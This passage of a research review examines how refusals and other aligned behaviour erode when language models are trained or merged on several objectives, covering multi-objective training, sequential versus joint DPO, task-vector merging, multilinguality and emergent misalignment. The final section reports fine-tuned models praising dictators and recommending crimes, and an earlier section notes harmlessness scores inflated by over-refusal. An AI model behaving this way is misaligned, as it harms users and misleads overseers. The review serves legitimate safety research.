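Lu and Jiang acknowledge that negative covariance doesn't explain this fall. The covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1 percent of the training prompts. The law also describes only one small training step, while the fall built up over hundreds. The law did better on a test of following explicit instructions, where the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42 percent of prompts. Helpfulness fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while instruction-following rose by 0.19. But the helpfulness reward was only a word count, capped at 150 words, and the fall in helpfulness was barely larger than the variation between seeds.

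Training on clarity alone reduced accuracy far more than training on all three objectives. With clarity as the only objective, accuracy rose to nearly 50 percent as a side effect and then fell to 13.4 percent, with nothing in the reward to prevent the fall. Even a one-third weight on accuracy prevented most of that drop. A developer who adds new objectives is therefore likely to lose less safety by keeping a safety reward than by dropping it.

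The outcome also depended heavily on the model. Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly below its peak while another improved. They tried ten methods, including one of their own, on each of two versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, and 18 of those 20 runs showed interference. On Qwen3 1.7B, seven of the nine existing methods improved all three objectives. Of the other two, equal fixed weights caused interference and one method failed to learn.

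Some instruction-trained models ended up less accurate than they began, even though accuracy was one of the rewards. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 1.5B started at 48 percent and finished at 38 to 46 percent under nine of the ten methods. Among larger models, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 50 to 38 percent and Ministral 8B from 74 to 51. These results are more directly relevant to erosion than those for the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which could hardly solve any problems before training. Qwen3 8B improved from 31 to 80 percent on one set of problems and from 49 to 95 on another. Each figure comes from a single run.

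Lu and Jiang suggest that training can get stuck near solutions that favour the easy objectives, especially if the model initially gives the best answer little probability. They give conditions under which this can't happen, but those conditions guarantee only that the combined score reaches its maximum. The score on one objective can still fall during training.

Conflicting gradients were not the cause either, since the gradients of the three objectives were mostly at right angles or slightly aligned. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning across several domains. The full gradients showed almost no conflict, even while training damaged performance on an earlier domain. The paper traces the interference to small parts of the network that several domains share. This fits the small-change formula, in which two updates can look unrelated overall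 and still conflict in the few directions that most affect behaviour.

Lu and Jiang's results can't show whether damage grows faster than linearly, because they compare only one objective with three. Final accuracy fell from 53.5 percent with accuracy as the only objective to 35.9 percent with brevity and clarity added. A model trained on accuracy and one other objective would finish at 44.7 percent if the damage were linear, above that if it accelerated and below it if it slowed. Testing this would require pairing accuracy with brevity and with clarity separately, since the two may do different amounts of damage. The test would also have to separate the effect of adding objectives from the effect of reducing the weight on accuracy, which dropped from 100 percent to a third.

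The results also provide little evidence about refusals. In the one safety experiment, the harmlessness reward came from a classifier that detects toxic language rather than compliance with harmful requests. The model scored 0.999 both before and after training.

### More objectives, more disagreements

Training data gives one rough measure of how conflict grows with the number of objectives. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies datasets that label which of two answers is better for each objective. It counts a pair of answers as conflicting if the better answer differs between any two objectives.

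| Dataset | Objectives | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.86% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.89% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.94% |
| BeaverTails | 2 | 53.83% |

If each larger HelpSteer set includes the smaller one, the disagreement rate can't fall as objectives are added, because a new objective never removes an existing disagreement. But the increase slows, from 4.0 points for the fourth objective to 2.1 for the fifth. Which objectives a developer combines matters much more than how many. BeaverTails' two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, disagree three times as often as HelpSteer's five.

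To test how these rates of conflict in the data affect a model, Li and colleagues trained models on equally large samples in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 percent of pairs conflicted. As the share of conflicting pairs rose, performance on both objectives fell, more for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and level of detail. At 90 percent, one method produced models hardly better than the original.

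The mathematics of DPO suggests that conflicting pairs, where two objectives prefer opposite answers, mostly cancel out. Let h measure how much more the model favours the first answer over the second than it originally did. One objective contributes a loss of −log σ(h) and the other −log σ(−h), where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. With equal weights, their sum is lowest at h = 0, where the model's original preference is unchanged. Conflicting data would then keep a model from learning new aligned behaviour, but wouldn't necessarily erode what it already had.

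### From one objective to three

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) report refusal results for one, two and three objectives in *OrthAlign*. They used DPO to train a Llama 3 model sequentially on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, and also tested a joint method. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model answered safely after sequential training, with two different data sources for the later stages.

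| Objectives trained | UltraFeedback data | HelpSteer2 data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Harmlessness | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| + helpfulness | 66.5% | 71.2% |
| + truthfulness | 52.7% | 51.9% |

With UltraFeedback, helpfulness training removed 23.9 points and truthfulness training removed 13.8. With HelpSteer2, they removed 19.1 and 19.3. In log-odds, the second loss, from truthfulness training, was clearly smaller than the first in both cases, at 0.58 compared with 1.55 for UltraFeedback and 0.83 compared with 1.33 for HelpSteer2.

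The same results look like acceleration if each stage's loss is measured as a share of the gain that remained before it. Harmlessness training had raised the safe rate by 43.7 points. With UltraFeedback, the helpfulness stage erased 55 percent of that gain, and the truthfulness stage erased 70 percent of what was left. With HelpSteer2, the shares were 44 and 79 percent. This measure makes sense only if the safe rate can't fall below the original model's 46.7 percent, but training on helpfulness alone lowered it to 38.5 percent.

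These runs all used the same training order, so truthfulness may erode earlier behaviour more or less than helpfulness does, regardless of when it is trained. Two later objectives are also too few to show how erosion changes as more are added.

The joint method, MODPO, takes the loss for one objective and builds the rewards for the others into it, with equal weights. The next table compares it with sequential DPO, including results for a Mistral 7B model.

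| Model and data | Two objectives, sequential | Two, joint | Three, sequential | Three, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 66.5% | 49.5% | 52.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 71.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 71.0% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 51.0% | 62.2% | 27.1% | 58.1% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 45.1% | 66.2% | 39.2% | 71.4% |

Under joint training, adding truthfulness as a third objective raised the safe rate in three of the four cases, even though the weight on harmlessness dropped from a half to a third. Under sequential training, adding truthfulness lowered the safe rate in all four. Joint training was safer than sequential training in two of the four cases with two objectives, and in all four with three. The advantage of joint training therefore seems to grow with the number of objectives, at least when safety would otherwise be trained first and each new objective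 would add another stage after it.

Lin, Xu and colleagues warn that repeated updates in the same directions can make the size of a layer's weights grow faster than linearly, or even exponentially. This can't happen if no update is larger than τ, because by the triangle inequality, T updates add at most Tτ to that size, whatever their directions. Their own proof of linear growth uses this inequality, in a step that doesn't require the updates to be at right angles. Bounds on a whole network's sensitivity multiply the layers' sizes together and can grow faster, but a loose upper bound on sensitivity is little evidence about the network's refusals.

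### A gap that longer training doesn't close

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that training in sequence can leave a lasting deficit. They considered a model trained by DPO for T steps and then by supervised fine-tuning for another T, and defined the gap as

G = λf_DPO + (1 − λ)f_SFT − the lowest value this sum can take

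where f_DPO and f_SFT are the two losses and λ sets the balance between them. For some datasets, the expected gap stays above a fixed positive amount however long both stages last, whatever the balance. More steps in the second stage only bring the model closer to that objective's own optimum.

They also analysed a method that picks one of the two objectives at random at each step. Its gap shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T, so enough training brings the gap arbitrarily close to zero.

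The result shows that sequential training fails on some datasets, but it doesn't establish that this happens on ordinary ones. It also assumes a simplified model in which only the final layer learns. Both losses are then bowl-shaped, which makes the joint problem easy. In real networks, standard training on a sum of losses can stall even where one solution would satisfy every objective, as *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) points out. The proof also covers only two objectives, so it doesn't show how the gap grows as a developer adds more.

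Fernando and colleagues' experiments suggest that the gap can be large in practice. They trained Llama 3 8B on human preferences and general instructions, splitting the training between the two in three ways. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' answers with reference answers.

| Training on instructions : preferences | Win rate, sequential | Win rate, joint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 57.2% | 81.9% |
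| 2 : 2 | 65.6% | 84.2% |
| 1 : 3 | 59.4% | 88.4% |

Scores on the MMLU knowledge test differed by no more than 0.6 points between the two methods, so the model lost much of its preferred behaviour under sequential training but hardly any knowledge. Win rates don't measure how often a model refuses, though, and a more helpful answer can win without being safer.

Random alternation did about as well as joint training, with win rates between 85.8 and 88.3 percent. Alternation is still a form of sequential training, but each stage lasts only a step or so. Apparently, training needs to return to each objective often, but each update doesn't need to include both.

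### When a sequence does as well

Studies of reinforcement learning are more divided. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports two problems when a model is trained on chat and mathematics one after the other. The second stage damages the skill learned in the first, and the first stage can also limit how much the model learns in the second. This second problem, termed rigidity, matters for interpreting forgetting curves, since a later objective may do less damage simply because the model learns less from it.

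*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found no such penalty when it trained agents, models that act in a simulated environment, in five environments one after another. The agents forgot little and did about as well as those trained on a random mixture of all five. Earlier evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. This may explain part of the difference from Fernando and colleagues' results, but it doesn't explain the damage in the study of chat and mathematics.

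A model trained on several objectives at once can do worse on each than a model trained on that objective alone. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) compared a Qwen3 4B model trained jointly on four domains with copies trained on one domain each. The joint model did clearly worse in mathematics, chat and instruction-following, and slightly worse in code. A joint run divides its steps among the domains, so the gap may reflect less training on each domain as well as interference between them.

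In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, the jointly trained model also scored lower in mathematics than a specialist model. For a model trained on the domains in sequence, a short period of further mathematics training raised its mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, close to the specialist's, with little change in the other domains. This quick recovery suggests that the model had kept much of the skill, as in the experiments on shallow forgetting.

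### Languages as objectives

Multilingual models are trained on the most objectives at once. Each language is a separate objective for the same weights, and some models learn hundreds of languages. Performance in each language declines as others are added, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) fitted a law for this decline. The study covered 774 training runs, more than 400 languages and models with 10 million to 8 billion weights. When a model is trained on K languages, the part of its loss that comes from limited size grows in proportion to K^0.11, while the part that comes from limited data shrinks in proportion to K^−0.04.

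Doubling the number of languages raises the part of the loss limited by model size by about 8 percent and lowers the part limited by data by about 3 percent. Relative to the size-limited loss for a single language, the second language adds 7.9 percent, the third 4.9 percent and the fourth 3.6 percent, so each additional language adds less than the one before. The increase is also smaller in larger models, so a developer can compensate for extra languages by adding parameters.

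The effect of training on two languages at once varies widely between pairs. Longpre and colleagues trained models on two languages in equal parts and measured how many tokens they needed to match a model trained on one. A score of zero means they needed exactly twice as many, and a negative score means they needed more, which indicates interference. The average was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every language they were paired with.

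Training a model on related languages together may not reduce its performance. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that adding Slavic languages to translation models helped in every variation tested. Adding English either improved translation between the Slavic languages or made no difference.

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) found a much harsher result in models that correct informal spelling. A model of fixed size did best with two or three languages and was about 40 percent worse with twelve, or 52 percent worse when the total amount of data was also fixed. The first additions helped and later ones hurt, so the effect of adding another language did get worse for a while, and a law with a single exponent can't describe that change of direction.

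Such declines may be avoidable in theory. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that a model's internal representations can keep their quality if their capacity grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would then take the same extra capacity as going from 100 to 1,000. The models in its experiments still declined, by amounts that depended on the data, the computing power and the test.

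Much of the decline may come from dilution. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) related each language family's loss to its share of the training data. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the number of languages and the amount of data separately. Adding languages did not hurt English as long as the amount of English text stayed the same. Under a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, however, each added language leaves less data for the others.

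The comparison between refusals and languages is limited. A multilingual model is trained on all its languages throughout, whereas a customer's fine-tuning data usually contains no refusals. A language also takes up far more of a model's capacity than refusing does. But the finding about English suggests a test for developers who train safety and other tasks together. They could add tasks while keeping the number of safety examples constant. If refusals survived that but weakened when new tasks replaced safety examples, the cause would be dilution rather than the number of objectives.

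## What do merged models show about adding many objectives?

As researchers merge more separately trained models, the overlap between their weight changes can grow faster than linearly, but the merged model's behaviour doesn't worsen as quickly. The most direct evidence comes from a merge of four preferences, where adding two preferences together reduced harmlessness by about the sum of the reductions from adding each alone. Some merges do collapse, but this depends more on how far the merge moves the weights than on how many objectives it combines.

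### Adding task vectors

Merging adds the task vectors, or weight changes, of several separately trained copies to the weights θ₀ that they all started from. With task vectors τ₁ to τₙ, the merged model has the weights

θ₀ + α(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The coefficient α scales the changes that the merge adds. With α = 1, the merge adds every change in full, and with α = 1/n, the result is the average of the n trained models.

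Merging makes it easy to vary the number of objectives. Six training runs give six task vectors, which a researcher can add in 63 different combinations without further training. The order of the objectives can't affect the result. Each objective's update also stays the same whatever else is in the merge, as the small-change formula assumes.

A merge shows how fixed weight changes combine, which is only part of what happens when a developer keeps training the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a finished chat model, the new objective starts from weights that earlier objectives have already changed, which doesn't happen in a merge. Merging also does not correct conflicts between the objectives, whereas joint training would.

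### Image classifiers with up to eight tasks

In the first experiments with task vectors, in 2022, image classifiers merged from two tasks kept 98.9 percent of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and a merge of all eight tasks kept 91.2 percent. A single model trained jointly on all eight reached 99.4 percent, so the network had the capacity for every task, and most of the loss came from merging.

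These figures suggest that the loss grows roughly linearly with the number of tasks. Adding the second task caused a 1.1 percent loss, and adding all seven tasks after the first caused an 8.8 percent loss, or about 1.3 percent per task. Eight tasks form 28 pairs, so if the loss had grown in proportion to the number of pairs, it would have reached about 31 percent.

Later tests of the same method often gave worse results. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that plain addition kept between 77 and 91 percent of the specialised models' accuracy across six vision and text models. In *BYOM*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy fell rapidly under four standard merging methods as they added image tasks. They also split a set of car photographs into two tasks that shared no types of car. Merging the two specialist models gave far lower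 accuracy than using them separately, whatever the coefficient, so even very similar tasks can interfere.

### Interference between preferences

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, merged up to four preferences into Llama 3.2 3B: helpfulness, harmlessness, psychological support and honesty. For each preference, they used DPO to train one copy of the model to favour the better answers and another, with the labels swapped, to favour the worse ones. The preference vector is the difference between the two copies' weights. They added these vectors to a version of the model they had already fine-tuned on Alpaca.

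To measure interference, they used a score that Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, calls singular task interference. For one weight matrix it is

‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

Each vector's change to the matrix breaks down into a few main directions. U lists the output directions of all the vectors side by side, V lists the matching input directions, and Σ holds their strengths. UᵀU contains the overlap between every pair of output directions, and subtracting the identity matrix I removes each direction's overlap with itself. The bars sum the absolute values of all the entries. The score is zero when the vectors' directions are at right angles to one another and rises as they overlap. Liang and colleagues kept the eight strongest directions of each vector and combined the scores of the 32 matrices with the largest changes.

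| Preferences merged | Interference score | Pairs | Score per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Those two + psychological support | 1.08 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Those two + honesty | 1.16 | 3 | 0.39 |
| All four | 2.33 | 6 | 0.39 |

The score per pair is roughly constant, so the total grows with the number of pairs, n(n−1)/2, which is faster than linear growth in the number of preferences, n. The third preference adds about 0.7 and the fourth about 1.2. Cross terms come to outnumber own terms in the small-change formula for the same reason.

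Much of that growth follows from how the score is defined. It sums overlaps without dividing by the number of vectors, so it would rise faster than linearly even if each new preference overlapped with the others only as much as the earlier ones did.

The score also doesn't measure whether an overlap is harmful. Reversing one of two vectors would make it undo its preference but leave the score unchanged. The vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness had a cosine of 0.38, so they pointed partly the same way. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is why the two preferences conflicted so little, yet the score counts the agreement as interference.

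### What happened to the model's behaviour

The next table shows how reward models rated the same merges. Higher scores are better, and zero has no special meaning.

| Preferences merged | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Psychological support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Those two + psychological support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
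| Those two + honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

The model with all four vectors beat the starting model on every preference, although its interference score was almost six times as high as with two vectors. It kept 84 percent of the harmlessness gained from the first two.

The table also allows a small test of whether two added objectives lower a score by more than the sum of their separate effects. When Liang and colleagues added psychological support to the first two preferences, the harmlessness score fell by 0.68. Adding honesty instead lowered it by 0.22, and adding both lowered it by 0.92, almost exactly the sum. The choice of scale matters less here than it would with percentages, because these scores have no floor or ceiling. Each point of difference between two answers' scores adds 1 to the log-odds the reward model assigns to the higher-scoring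 answer being preferred.

Psychological support lowered helpfulness by 0.35 and honesty raised it by 0.88. These changes add up to a gain of 0.53, but the two objectives together lowered helpfulness by 0.38. The same merge was therefore additive for harmlessness, but its effect on helpfulness was superadditive, meaning that the loss was worse than the sum of the separate effects.

With pairwise interference, total damage can grow with the square of the number of objectives while the damage to any one aligned behaviour grows linearly. Four preferences form six pairs, but only three include harmlessness, and each further preference adds one more such pair. Two other objectives could still jointly damage harmlessness, as the cross terms allow, but there is little sign of that in these scores.

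Merging can leave a behaviour it doesn't target below its starting level. In a merge without an honesty vector, adding psychological support took the honesty score to −1.86, compared with −1.58 in the starting model.

A high harmlessness score can also come from refusing too much. When Liang and colleagues built the first two vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, harmlessness rose from 3.59 to 5.48, but the refusal rating on ordinary factual questions, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.16 to 0.71. They didn't report refusals for the merges of three and four preferences, so some of the harmlessness that remained in those merges could be over-refusal.

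### Which task vectors interfere

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, looked for interference in a model's outputs instead of its weights. A language model gives every possible next token a score before turning the scores into probabilities. If tasks A and B don't interact, the merged model's scores should be

scores with A + scores with B − scores of the original model

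Their interference ratio is the average distance between this prediction and the merged model's actual output, divided by the average distance between the merged and original models' outputs. A ratio of zero means the two effects add up.

They trained LoRA task vectors for Qwen2.5 1.5B, scaled them to equal length and combined a coding vector with several partners.

| Partner of the coding vector | Interference ratio |
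|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% |
| Safety | 8.5% |
| Another coding vector, trained with a different seed | 9.3% |

The code and safety vectors interfered far more than the code and mathematics vectors did. But two vectors with the same purpose interfered most, so a high ratio doesn't mean that two objectives conflict. Adding two similar vectors pushes the model twice as far in one direction, where its response may no longer be proportional to the push.

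The result depended heavily on the prompts. The ratio for code and safety exceeded the ratio for code and mathematics by 6.0 percentage points on coding prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but by only 0.1 on mathematics prompts. The gaps on coding prompts and general instructions also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger Qwen model, and a smaller Qwen model in which all the weights were trained.

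Zhu and colleagues then predicted that two new tasks, summarising and translating, would interfere more with safety or general instructions than with mathematics. All eight comparisons matched the prediction. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the comparisons share the same few vectors and there was a 1 in 12 chance that all eight would match at random.

The format of a prompt can also hide interference. On one set of public coding prompts, the gap between the two pairs was 6.9 points. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts in the instruction template used during training, the gap shrank to 0.3, but in a chat format the vectors had never been trained on, it was 12.5. Zhu's companion paper, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), attributes the shrinkage to the measure's denominator. The training template makes the vectors change the output about 13 times as much,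 but their interaction stays about the same size and so looks negligible by comparison.

### Merging up to six tasks

Zhu also varied the number of tasks, using vectors for mathematics, code, general instructions, safety, summarising and translating. The table gives averages over three seeds at a coefficient of 1. The drops are relative to a model with a single task vector.

| Tasks merged | Interference ratio | Average drop in score |
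|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 5.6 points |
| 4 | 19.8% | 3.2 points |
| 6 | 82.1% | 12.0 points |

Between two tasks and six, interference rose about 250-fold while the damage roughly doubled. The damage was smaller with four tasks than with two. One seed improved with four tasks, which suggests that the effects of different tasks can partly cancel each other.

The 250-fold rise is probably exaggerated. Zhu measured all the ratios using the training template, which hides interference between two vectors but evidently not between six. The code and safety vectors alone had a ratio of 8.5 percent on coding prompts without the template.

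The coefficient mattered more than the number of tasks. When it was raised from 1 to 1.5, the six-task merge's average coding score fell to 42 percent, while a single vector at 1.5 scored about 91 percent. If the vectors are at right angles, merging two, four and six tasks at a coefficient of 1 moves the weights by 1.4, 2.0 and 2.4 times the length of one vector, and merging six at 1.5 moves them by 3.7 times. Damage could therefore increase faster the further the weights move, even though it didn't rise steadily with the number of tasks.

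The scores are a rough guide, because the tests were better at detecting collapse than skill. The original model scored slightly higher on code than the model trained on code, and the mathematics test had only eight questions. Although safety was one of the six tasks, Zhu scored only code and mathematics. An easy way to measure the effect on safety would be to add the other five vectors to a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and count its refusals after each addition.

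### Why measured interference did not predict the damage

The correlation between the interference ratio and the damage was 0.39 across all 27 merges in Zhu's grid, but −0.32 among the six-task merges. One reason is that the ratio levelled off near 1 while the damage kept growing with the coefficient.

Zhu also tested whether the interaction between the vectors caused the collapse. While the six-task merged model was running, Zhu replaced its internal state with the sum of the changes that the six vectors would have made separately, which removed only the interaction. If the interaction had caused the collapse, the model should have recovered, but its coding score stayed between 25 and 39 percent, compared with about 90 percent for the model trained on code alone.

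Adding the separate changes together was therefore enough to break the model. As in the earlier examples of pass-or-fail scoring, effects that add up exactly inside a model can still look superadditive in its test results.

However, removing only a quarter of the interaction raised the coding score in all three seeds, though it made the model worse at predicting the coding specialist's answers. Zhu has no explanation for this.

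Comparing merging methods shows that the ratio can be misleading. Zhu merged the same six vectors in four ways, each with a coefficient of 1.5. Trimming keeps only the largest 20 percent of each vector's changes. TIES also trims, then chooses a single direction for each weight that some vectors would raise and others would lower. DARE deletes 90 percent of the changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

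| Method | Coding score | Interference ratio | Distance from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 84% | 93% | 26.7 |
| Trimming | 73% | 77% | 31.2 |
| Plain addition | 42% | 64% | 38.1 |
| DARE | 18% | 68% | 44.7 |

The best merge had the highest interference ratio. The distance between the merged model's internal states and those of the specialised models (last column) ranked all four methods correctly. It also ranked the methods correctly in the most degraded merges of a 7-billion-parameter model. In those merges, the interference ratio no longer ranked the methods backwards, but it hardly differed between them.

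### What predicts a collapse

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, looked for a warning sign that a developer could calculate before merging. They start from the variance of the task vectors, which measures how much the specialised models disagree about each weight. If I is the average variance, K the number of models and c the coefficient applied to their average change, the score is

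c√(I/K)

Lee, Eo and colleagues applied the score to 22 merges of two to eight models, mostly public ones. Seven merges were destructive, which usually meant that the average test result was more than 10 points below the original model's. The other 15 ended within about a point of the original or above it, and none fell in between. A single threshold on the score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the others. The team predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before running the tests, and 12 of those predictions were right.

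All seven destructive merges combined two models, while the merges of six and eight did no harm. This is weak evidence that the number of objectives hardly matters, because the larger merges also used a much smaller share of each specialist's change. Lee, Eo and colleagues averaged the changes and then, by default, divided the average by the number of models again. Each specialist in the merge of eight therefore contributed at most one sixty-fourth of its change, compared with up to a quarter in a merge of two. The merge of eight scored 68.0, almost the same as the original model's 68.1, perhaps because so little had changed.

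The same rescaling explains an odd result with Qwen2.5 7B. Merging its mathematics and coding versions lowered the average score from 68.0 to 49.5, but adding a general instruction-following version to the merge gave 68.6. The procedure first shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest. The warning score fell about a hundredfold with the third model, far more than the change in K and c can account for, so the third vector was probably much shorter than the others. Adding it raised the average score more by shrinking the mathematics and coding vectors than by resolving a conflict between them.

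Their noise model gives a clearer prediction for merges that add every vector in full. If the harmful parts of the vectors are independent and equally large, adding K vectors produces K times the variance of adding one. The disturbance then grows linearly with K, as it does when weight changes are at right angles to each other.

How long and how hard developers train each specialist may matter more than how many specialists they merge. Lee, Eo and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. The pair's warning score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Merging the models was harmless after a billion tokens each. Another billion at five times the learning rate made each model better in its own field, but the merged model then lost 20.3 points, as the researchers had predicted. The average size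 of the weight changes also separated destructive from harmless merges almost perfectly, without any measure of disagreement.

Signs of direct conflict, where specialists push the same weight in opposite directions, were unexpectedly more common in harmless merges than in harmful ones. The score missed two collapses. In one, merging a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version reduced performance from 68.1 to 39.3, although the two should have had few conflicts. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and Lee, Eo and colleagues warn that a merge that passes them still needs separate safety tests.

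## Do personas and bad habits add up to more than their parts?

Fine-tuning on harmless data mostly weakens refusals, but fine-tuning on bad data can also teach a model a new character that appears in conversations on any topic. The most direct test of whether several kinds of bad data do more harm together than apart had results that depended on how the harm was scored. No study has varied the number of harmless personas in a model and measured the effect on its earlier aligned behaviour.

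### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that follows training on narrowly bad data.

As a control, the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, although the models had learned to write nearly the same tokens. The misalignment therefore depended on the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

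The rate of misaligned answers depends strongly on the questions asked, as Nadaf points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Emergent misalignment differs from ordinary forgetting. A model that has forgotten its refusals explains how to shoplift if a user asks, while a model with emergent misalignment might suggest shoplifting to a user who only wants to save money. The attack success rate can miss emergent misalignment because it measures only responses to harmful requests. To detect it, researchers ask harmless, open-ended questions and count the answers that a judge model rates as misaligned but coherent.

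Misalignment depended heavily on the content of the data in one controlled comparison. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models on the same 1,000 questions about extreme sports, paired with either dangerous or safe answers. The dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4 percent, and the safe ones to at most 0.46 percent.

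### Why a narrow lesson spreads

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. A model that can infer who is speaking can predict the text better, so pretraining may teach it to represent many personas.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of emergent misalignment. In the first, the bad answers in the training data are evidence about their author, and the model shifts towards the kind of author who would write them. In the second, the weight changes that teach the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour, causing broad misalignment as a side effect.

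The first explanation gives a reason to expect several bad lessons to reinforce one another. Suppose one writer in 100 is bad at any given subject, independently of the others, and one in 10,000 is reckless about everything. A writer who gives bad medical advice is then 100 times more likely to be just bad at medicine than to be reckless about everything. If the writer also gives bad financial advice, the two possibilities are equally likely, and bad advice on a third subject makes general recklessness 100 times more likely. The probability of recklessness rises from about 1 percent after one subject to 50 percent after two and 99 percent after three, although each subject adds the same 4.6 to its log-odds.

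In real models, training on one subject is often enough for a persona or bad habit to spread to others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to be sycophantic or to invent facts in one subject did the same in others, while a trained "evil" character appeared more weakly. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often models showed a persona inside and outside the training subject. On a scale similar to log-odds, the relationship was often a straight line, with no sign of a threshold where a narrow persona suddenly becomes general.

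How misalignment spreads can depend more on the task than on the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained models on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations and tested them on all 12. Misalignment spread fairly evenly across subjects but was usually strongest on the task used in training. Training on bad advice in several subjects may therefore be closer to repeating one objective than to adding several.

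### A persona subspace

Nadaf looked for a general "reckless author" inside Qwen2.5 14B Instruct before any bad training. The model wrote answers to 12 questions in each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports and code. It then read each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference between the model's internal states reflected the description of the writer.

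Nadaf averaged this difference over the tokens of each answer at 24 layers, which gave 288 vectors per subject, and kept their four main directions. These directions span a small subspace of the 5,120-dimensional internal state. The subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by 51 percent on average, compared with 0.08 percent for random subspaces. Most of this overlap lay outside the directions for writing style.

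Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its internal state at three layers. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent (interval 21.3 to 34.6) to 0.0 percent. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left the share at 27.5 percent.

However, the model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was trained on, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention may therefore have prevented it from learning to play any bad character. The random control used the same number of directions but did not match how much of the model's internal activity they carried, so it may have been a milder intervention. Removing the persona subspace only after training, while the model was answering, eliminated 36 percent of the misalignment.

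The reverse experiment provides better evidence that the subspace represents a bad character. Adding it to the internal state of the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised the misalignment rate steadily as the amount added increased, up to 45.4 percent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

### One budget of bad data, four subjects

To test for superadditivity, Nadaf kept the amount of bad data at about 230,000 tokens of answers and varied the number of subjects. The subjects were insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Some runs used only one subject, and others split the tokens equally among two or four. All runs had the same number of training steps and tokens per step.

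The test used 52 prompts unrelated to the training subjects. Nadaf measured, in nats, how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of prepared misaligned and aligned answers to these prompts. An increase of one nat multiplies an answer's probability by about 2.72. The main measure, chosen before the run, was the increase for misaligned answers.

That rise was 128.2 nats for the four-subject mixture. When Nadaf trained a separate model on each subject's quarter of the data, the four rises added up to 472.2 nats, so by the usual definition the effects were far from superadditive. But this comparison means little because the measure saturates quickly. Training on insecure code alone produced a rise of 105.6 nats with an eighth of the budget and only 111.8 with the full budget.

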